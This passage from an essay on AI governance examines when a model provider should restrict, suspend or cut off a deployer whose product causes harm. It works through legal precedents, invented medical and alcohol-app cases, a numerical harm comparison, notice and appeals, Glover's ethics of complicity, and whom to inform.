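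American courts are more reluctant to impose a duty to deal. The Supreme Court made a limited exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a dominant ski company ended a long-standing joint ticket with its smaller rival. Cursor could have compared itself to the smaller company, since OpenAI was a long-standing supplier and a competitor. But Cursor also offered several other companies' models, and its co-founder had played down its reliance on OpenAI's.

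A dominant provider that cited safety as its reason would also need evidence. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to keep rivals' nails out of its tools and defended this by saying the nails were dangerous. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), an EU court replied that public authorities enforce safety law, and noted that Hilti had never reported the danger to British authorities. A model provider has a stronger case when its own model's answers are causing the harm, but its explanation will still be easier to defend if it tells a regulator about the danger before cutting off a competitor.

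A government can sometimes force a provider to supply it, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic, but most deployers have to rely on their contracts.

### A medical app without its nurse

In an invented example, a Belgian company sells an app that reads patients' symptoms and blood tests and recommends treatment. The app runs on one of the largest models. A nurse checks every recommendation, as the model provider's usage policy requires. In December 2026 the company dismisses the nurse to save money, and the app begins sending its recommendations straight to patients.

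The provider's traffic looks the same as before, because the nurse worked on the company's side of the API. The provider must already have given the company its usage policy and described the model's limitations. The AI Act does not specifically require the provider to check that the nurse is still there.

Software that recommends treatment for individual patients is normally a medical device in the EU. The company is the device's manufacturer, so it has to show that the app is safe without the nurse, and regulators can order the app off the market. From August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will generally apply to such an app too. An app already on sale before then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Dismissing the nurse in 2026 therefore would not bring the app under those rules, but a similar change in 2029 might.

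Suppose a patient dies because the app fails to flag a dangerous potassium level. The company must report the death to the medical-device authority. The model provider must also report what it knows to the AI Office, because an AI system has led to a death. But the provider may first learn of the death from the news unless its contract requires the company to notify it.

If the app and the patient were in California, the provider would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, because only one person died and the model gave bad advice without escaping anyone's control. The nurse's departure could matter more under federal device law. Software that advises a health professional may be exempt from regulation as a device if the professional can check the reasons for its advice. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, so the company could be selling an unauthorised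 device even though the model's instructions had not changed. As a component supplier, the provider would generally not have the manufacturer's duties.

The provider can suspend the company as soon as it learns that the nurse has gone, because the company has broken the usage policy. The Data Act's switching rules, platform law and competition law are unlikely to prevent this. The provider could also tell the medical-device authority, though its duty of confidentiality may limit what it can hand over. But no rule specifically requires the provider to do either before a patient is hurt.

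## How a provider could decide: harm, alternatives, notice and public statements

The law leaves most of these decisions to the provider's own staff, and no industry standard tells them how to make them. They could work through the problem in this order:

1. If the product could badly hurt someone within days, block the dangerous replies or suspend the account now, and investigate afterwards.
2. Ask whether the deployer wants the model for a purpose that the provider will not serve, even if another supplier would.
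3. If not, compare the harm from continuing, restricting and cutting off, allowing for the chance that the accusation is wrong.
4. Offer the deployer the best restriction in writing, with conditions and a deadline.
5. If the deployer refuses, cut it off only when that would do less harm than carrying on. Give as much notice as the danger allows, and a real chance to appeal.
6. Tell anyone else who needs to act.

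No company is known to follow this procedure, though parts of it come from published proposals.

### Published proposals

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for withdrawing access to a model in stages, from blocking single users to shutting the model down. Most of its advice is about preparation. A provider should decide beforehand what evidence would trigger each measure and who may order it, write the measures into its contracts, and define fallbacks for customers. In one hypothetical case, a company finds people using its model to destabilise a government, so it caps hourly use for everyone except customers already on a protected list, such as emergency services.

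They had in mind catastrophes that might kill millions, and mainly dangerous models rather than careless customers. But the preparation is useful in ordinary cases too, because a provider that already knows which of its deployers run crisis lines won't have to find out during an emergency. Fallbacks are less developed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to limit the disruption from a shutdown as an open research problem.

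*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a basic customer check in which the provider verifies who each API customer is, keeps request logs linked to that identity, and lets regulators or auditors see them under a documented procedure. OpenAI already keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period on Vertex is 90 days. But a provider can verify a customer's identity without knowing what the product does, so it should also ask who will use the product and what they would lose if it stopped.

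Proposals on appeals have mostly asked companies to describe what they do. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on whether they disclosed an appeals process and whether they told users which rule they had broken. A developer could earn the second point by admitting that it gave no reasons, because the index measured openness, not fairness. Even so, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only eight of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy.

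Openness has not obviously improved since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. The index had changed its questions and added new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but the scores of several companies included in both years also fell.

### Comparing the harms

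Suppose a company sells a chatbot for people who are trying to stop drinking. In long conversations it sometimes encourages heavy drinkers to stop overnight, which can cause fatal seizures. The provider needs four estimates:

- *h*, the expected harm per month if supply continues unchanged;
- *r*, the share of that harm that would remain after the deployer switched to another model;
- *T*, the number of months over which the provider compares its options;
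- *d*, the harm from the interruption itself, such as relapses among people who relied on the app at night.

Any unit will do if the provider uses it throughout. Here it is a hospital admission, or something equally bad.

If supply continues, the total harm is *hT*. If the provider cuts the company off, the total is *rhT* + *d*. A cut-off therefore reduces harm when

(1 − *r*)*hT* > *d*.

The provider could instead block any advice about how fast to stop drinking and tell the user to see a doctor. If this restriction removes a share *e* of the harm and causes some disruption of its own, *d′*, it does better than a cut-off when

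*ehT* − *d′* > (1 − *r*)*hT* − *d*.

Say the app causes 10 admissions a month, the company plans to replace it in six months, and 70% of the harm would return with another model. The interruption would cause 12 admissions. The restriction would prevent half the harm but cause two admissions among people who needed the blocked advice.

| Decision | Harm from the app | Harm from disruption | Total | Reduction |
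|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Cut off | 42 | 12 | 54 | 6 |
| Restrict | 30 | 2 | 32 | 28 |

The restriction prevents more than four times as much harm as the cut-off. The cut-off causes 12 admissions and prevents three a month, so it takes four months to prevent as many as it causes. If the company were going to fix the app within three months anyway, cutting it off would do more harm than good.

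The result depends heavily on *r*. With the other numbers unchanged, the cut-off is better than the restriction only if less than a third of the harm would return, and it is worse than doing nothing if more than 80% would return. *r* can exceed 1, because a deployer may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, as the maker of Project December arguably did.

To estimate *r*, the provider can ask where the danger comes from. If its own model has an unusual fault, a competitor's model may not share it, in which case *r* will be low. If the deployer designed the app to keep people talking for hours, the danger will probably remain after the deployer switches suppliers.

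*r* and *d* also tend to move in opposite directions. If a deployer can switch models in an afternoon, its service will hardly be interrupted, but most of the danger will continue on the new model, whereas a deployer that can't switch will stop both causing harm and helping anyone. A provider that assumes both little disruption and no substitution is probably overestimating the net benefit of a cutoff.

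### If the deployer refuses

The provider can impose some restrictions without the deployer's agreement by blocking replies on its own servers. Other restrictions need that agreement, because only the deployer can check users' ages, hire a nurse or redesign the app to end conversations sooner.

If the alcohol company refused a restriction of this kind, the provider should cut it off, because that would gain six and continuing would gain nothing. But if 90% of the harm would return with another model, the cut-off would cause a net loss of six, and a deployer that knew this might refuse the restriction, expecting the provider not to cut it off.

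It is usually worth asking the company to accept a restriction before cutting it off, even if it seems likely to refuse. Suppose the negotiation takes a month, during which the app carries on as before. Over the remaining five months, a restriction would prevent 23 admissions if the company agreed, and a cut-off would prevent three if it refused. An immediate cut-off would prevent six. Negotiating therefore prevents more admissions on average if the provider thinks the chance of agreement is above 15%. If the product were much more dangerous, the provider could suspend the service during the talks.

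A refusal should also raise the provider's estimate of *h*, because a company that won't fix a fault after seeing proof of it has probably left other faults unfixed.

### What a sudden interruption costs

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost a model without notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey*, from the newsletter Creators AI, reported that Fable 5 was offline by 5:45.

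The government was apparently worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find too. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access would return the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed that access returned as planned.

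Nobody has published an estimate of the harm from losing access. Some of the people who lost it were using the model to protect others. In an open letter quoted by Creators AI, 54 security and AI experts complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". But Anthropic's other models kept working, so many deployers could switch to a weaker one. Probably few had built much around a model that was three days old. O'Brien and colleagues had made the same point about two earlier chatbots that Microsoft and Meta withdrew within days of release. A deployer that lost every model from its only provider after two years would suffer far more harm.

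The order also affected many more people than the government meant to exclude. Creators AI explained that Anthropic could not check the citizenship of its API users, so it had to cut off Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. A small group of government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner than others. A provider that knows its customers well can cut off fewer people, but it has to collect more personal information.

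### How much notice to give

Notice lets a deployer find another model, warn its users and move their records, but it also prolongs the danger. Giving *n* months of notice allows (1 − *r*)*hn* of harm that an immediate cut-off would have prevented.

For the alcohol app, this comes to three admissions for one month's notice. If the company used the month to arrange a telephone helpline, and the harm from the interruption fell from 12 admissions to four, the notice would prevent eight admissions and allow three. The cut-off would then prevent 11 admissions overall instead of six. If the app were ten times as dangerous, the month would allow 30 admissions, more than any helpline could prevent. For the same reason, long notice suited Cursor but not Kumma.

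Blocking the worst replies during the notice period makes the wait less dangerous. The provider can also keep a reduced version of the old service running, for example one that lets users download their records but not start new conversations.

A provider needs a rule for how quickly to act, or it will end up responding fastest to whoever complains loudest. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic proposed scoring each new way around its safeguards, according to CMOtech US. The score would reflect how much the bypass lets an attacker do, in how many fields, how easily it can be weaponized, and how easily others could discover it. A provider might similarly score a deployer's case on how bad the likely injury is, whether it is permanent, how many people use the product, and whether they can tell that something is wrong.

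A provider should also give notice of restrictions, because a deployer can't retest its product or warn anyone if the provider silently swaps in a weaker model. The day before the government's order, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to say when it rejected or downgraded a request for national-security reasons. There is a case for giving less detail to someone who seems to be probing for weapons information, since an exact explanation would help them try again.

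### When the accusation may be wrong

The calculation so far assumes the provider knows that the app is dangerous. Often it will have only a complaint, a few transcripts and the deployer's denial. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, and keep *h* as the harm if it is true, so that the doubt isn't counted twice. If the accusation is false, a cut-off prevents no harm but still causes the interruption. The expected gain from a cut-off is therefore *p*(1 − *r*)*hT* − *d*, and the expected gain from the restriction is *pehT* − *d′*.

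With the same numbers, the cut-off is worth making only if the accusation is more than two-thirds likely to be true, while the restriction is worth making above about 7%. At even odds, the restriction would prevent 13 admissions on average, and the cut-off would add three. A provider with weak evidence can therefore block some replies straight away, but should look for better evidence before cutting the deployer off. If the deployer refuses the restriction at even odds, the provider should keep supplying it for now and run its own tests of the app.

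Providers can suspend accounts by mistake. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI posted on its status page that it had "incorrectly suspended" some users' accounts. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) recorded that OpenAI restored the accounts in under three hours. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) described another fault, which took about ten hours to resolve.

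These were technical errors that mainly affected ordinary users, not misjudgments about deployers. OpenAI could spot them quickly because they affected many people at once. If it wrongly suspended a single small company, OpenAI's staff would see nothing unusual, and the company would have to convince them of the mistake by itself.

One user, Madbaron (2026), wrote in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that OpenAI automatically rejected an appeal before fixing a mass error in its suspension system, then refused to look again because its decision was final. An OpenAI employee replied that this ban came a day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. Outsiders can't tell who was right. Either way, a rule against any second review is hard to defend, because a provider that discovers a fault in its suspension system should be able to reopen recent cases.

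Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't show how common wrongful bans are, because most banned users never appealed. Some of them were surely spammers, and some may have been innocent people who gave up. The figures also don't separate deployers from individuals.

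A deployer with a live product should get a specific explanation when it is suspended. The provider could name the rule the deployer broke, give at least one dated example, and list what would restore the service. Someone who had no part in the suspension should decide the appeal within two or three working days, because a mistaken suspension does more harm the longer the product is down. This process would cost too much for a million spam accounts, but not for the far smaller number of companies whose users would notice the loss of service.

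### Uncertain numbers and deterrence

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. A provider can rarely count the people a chatbot has hurt, let alone the people who would be hurt by losing it. Writing "*r* = 0.7" can make a guess look like a measurement, and a provider that wants to keep a large customer can always find a number that justifies doing so.

The provider can use a range of guesses, rather than precise figures, to see which option to try first. If between 40% and 90% of the harm would return, cutting off the alcohol app could have any effect from preventing 24 admissions to adding six. The restriction prevents 28 across that range because its result doesn't depend on *r*. Even if the restriction removed only 14% of the harm instead of half, it would still prevent more admissions than the cut-off as first estimated.

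Averages can also hide who gets hurt. A provider might reasonably decide that a child's death outweighs any amount of inconvenience, or give extra weight to harms suffered by people who never chose to use the product. It can do this by changing the unit in which it measures harm, as long as it does so before it knows which decision the calculation favors.

The comparison also leaves out deterrence. If other deployers hear that a company lost access to a model for ignoring a known danger, some of them may fix their own products. Call the harm this prevents *g* and count it in favor of the cut-off. In the example, the cut-off beats the restriction only if *g* exceeds 22 admissions. That is possible for a provider with thousands of deployers, but deterrence works only if the others learn what the company did wrong, so a secret suspension, or a public one without a stated reason, would do little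 to deter them. Harsh punishment can also encourage deployers to hide problems from the provider.

Deterrence helps with deployers who ignore warnings because they doubt the provider will act. A cut-off that does slightly more harm than good in the short term may be worthwhile if it makes later deployers take warnings seriously. A provider should announce in advance that it will cut deployers off on these grounds, because otherwise it would be punishing one deployer to deter others without having given it a chance to comply.

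### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

When *r* is 1, a cut-off prevents none of the harm but still causes disruption, so the comparison weighs against it. Even so, the provider may think it should not be the one to help cause the harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this problem in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation).

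Glover's main example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because somebody else would take it otherwise. He also mentions British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid, a case closer to a provider's position. He thought the defence that somebody else would do it anyway was very hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences.

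Glover first rejected a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm. A provider that handles a tenth of the requests in an abusive surveillance system can't excuse itself because its share is small.

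This doesn't settle the scientist's case, because the same weapons would exist even if he refused. For his case, Glover looked at the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead, and could criticise the research without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal might also make colleagues more willing to refuse, which would influence others in turn, an effect Glover called a spiral. Other hosts' refusals to take Parler look a little like a spiral, but OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

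If the side effects still don't justify refusing, Glover thought people should accept the argument and do the work. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong.

Glover was partly replying to Bernard Williams, who imagined a traveller in South America coming upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams denied that the answer was obvious, because it matters to people which acts are their own, though he didn't insist that the traveller should refuse. Glover answered that a person can overrule some moral feelings without losing their integrity. For example, someone repelled by experiments on animals may overrule that feeling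 after thinking about the medicine that results.

Others think Glover accepted the excuse too quickly. He argued that skipping a pointless vote is unfair to nobody, because nobody else has to work harder. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) object that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. If five providers had agreed not to supply a use, a sixth that supplied it would be exploiting their restraint, whether or not that made a difference. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, two providers that each use the other as an excuse are both at fault, since the harm would stop if both refused.

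A model provider's decision should depend on whether the harm is a defect in the deployer's product or the product's purpose. The alcohol company wants its users to get well, so a provider helps them by staying and blocking the bad advice, while leaving to avoid complicity sends some of them to hospital. If a militia wants a model to pick out dissidents to kill, there is no good service to protect, so interrupting it does no harm and *d* is zero. If *r* is also 1, supplying and refusing come out equal, and even a small objection to taking part in murder is enough reason to refuse.

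The decision is harder when one customer uses the model for both harmful and beneficial purposes. If a ministry uses the same account to hunt dissidents and to send ambulances, refusing all its requests would harm patients. The provider should try to separate the two uses, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry.

### Whom to tell

A provider should tell the people who can do something about the danger. Often that means only the deployer.

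| What the provider does | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Says nothing to outsiders | The accusation was wrong, or the provider has removed the danger and nobody else needs to act |
| Warns the deployer privately | The deployer can fix the problem before it is likely to hurt anyone |
| Notifies a regulator | The danger will outlast anything the provider can do, or the law requires a report |
| Makes a public statement | People are in danger, could protect themselves if they knew, and have not heard about it from the deployer |

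A high *r* is a good reason to go to a regulator. If the provider cuts off the alcohol app and does nothing else, 42 of the 60 expected admissions still happen. A health regulator may be able to order the whole app off the market, whichever model it uses.

The provider could also warn its competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend sharing information about threats across the industry. A warning would make it harder for the deployer to switch to another provider, but if the accusation were false, an innocent company might lose every possible supplier at once. It is safer to describe the fault without naming the deployer. Other providers can then test whether their own models tell heavy drinkers to stop overnight.

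Public statements carry the most legal risk. A company can sue for defamation over a false statement that damages its reputation. Truth is a defence, but in England the speaker has to prove it. In the United States, the company usually has to prove the statement false if it concerns a public matter. Many legal systems give more protection to an honest report to the authorities than to a press release, so a provider that is fairly sure of the danger but can't yet prove it should start with the regulator.

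The provider should also say what it saw and did, without commenting on the deployer's character. Others can check a claim like "We suspended this app because it advised heavy drinkers to stop overnight in 14 of our 200 test conversations", but they can't check "This company doesn't care whether its customers live". Aptiv's statement about Uber's test car was checkable.

Publishing users' messages raises a separate problem, because the provider has usually promised to keep them confidential, and people tell an alcohol app things they haven't told their families. The provider can avoid most of this problem by downloading the app and publishing its own test conversations. If the proof exists only in its logs, it could publish a count of the dangerous replies and give the regulator whatever the law allows. Courts in some countries excuse a breach of confidence that serves the public interest,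 but a provider shouldn't publish users' messages in the hope of winning that argument later.

Self-interest can distort all these choices. A provider may denounce a competitor and stay quiet about a large customer, or blame a deployer for a fault in the provider's own model. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law against unjust discrimination between similar customers, with exceptions for things like illegal activity and misuse that creates security risks. It reports that Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days to prepare for losing direct access to some Claude models, and says the proposed rule would have forbidden this. The listed exceptions don't clearly cover a product that is legal and secure but bad for children, so such a law would need to explicitly allow cut-offs for safety.

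A provider can apply the same test without a law. Before it cuts off a deployer, someone outside the sales team could ask whether the provider would also cut off one with the same fault that wasn't a competitor, or that paid a hundred times as much. If the provider does compete with the deployer, it should say so in its public statement and publish the conditions for restoring access.
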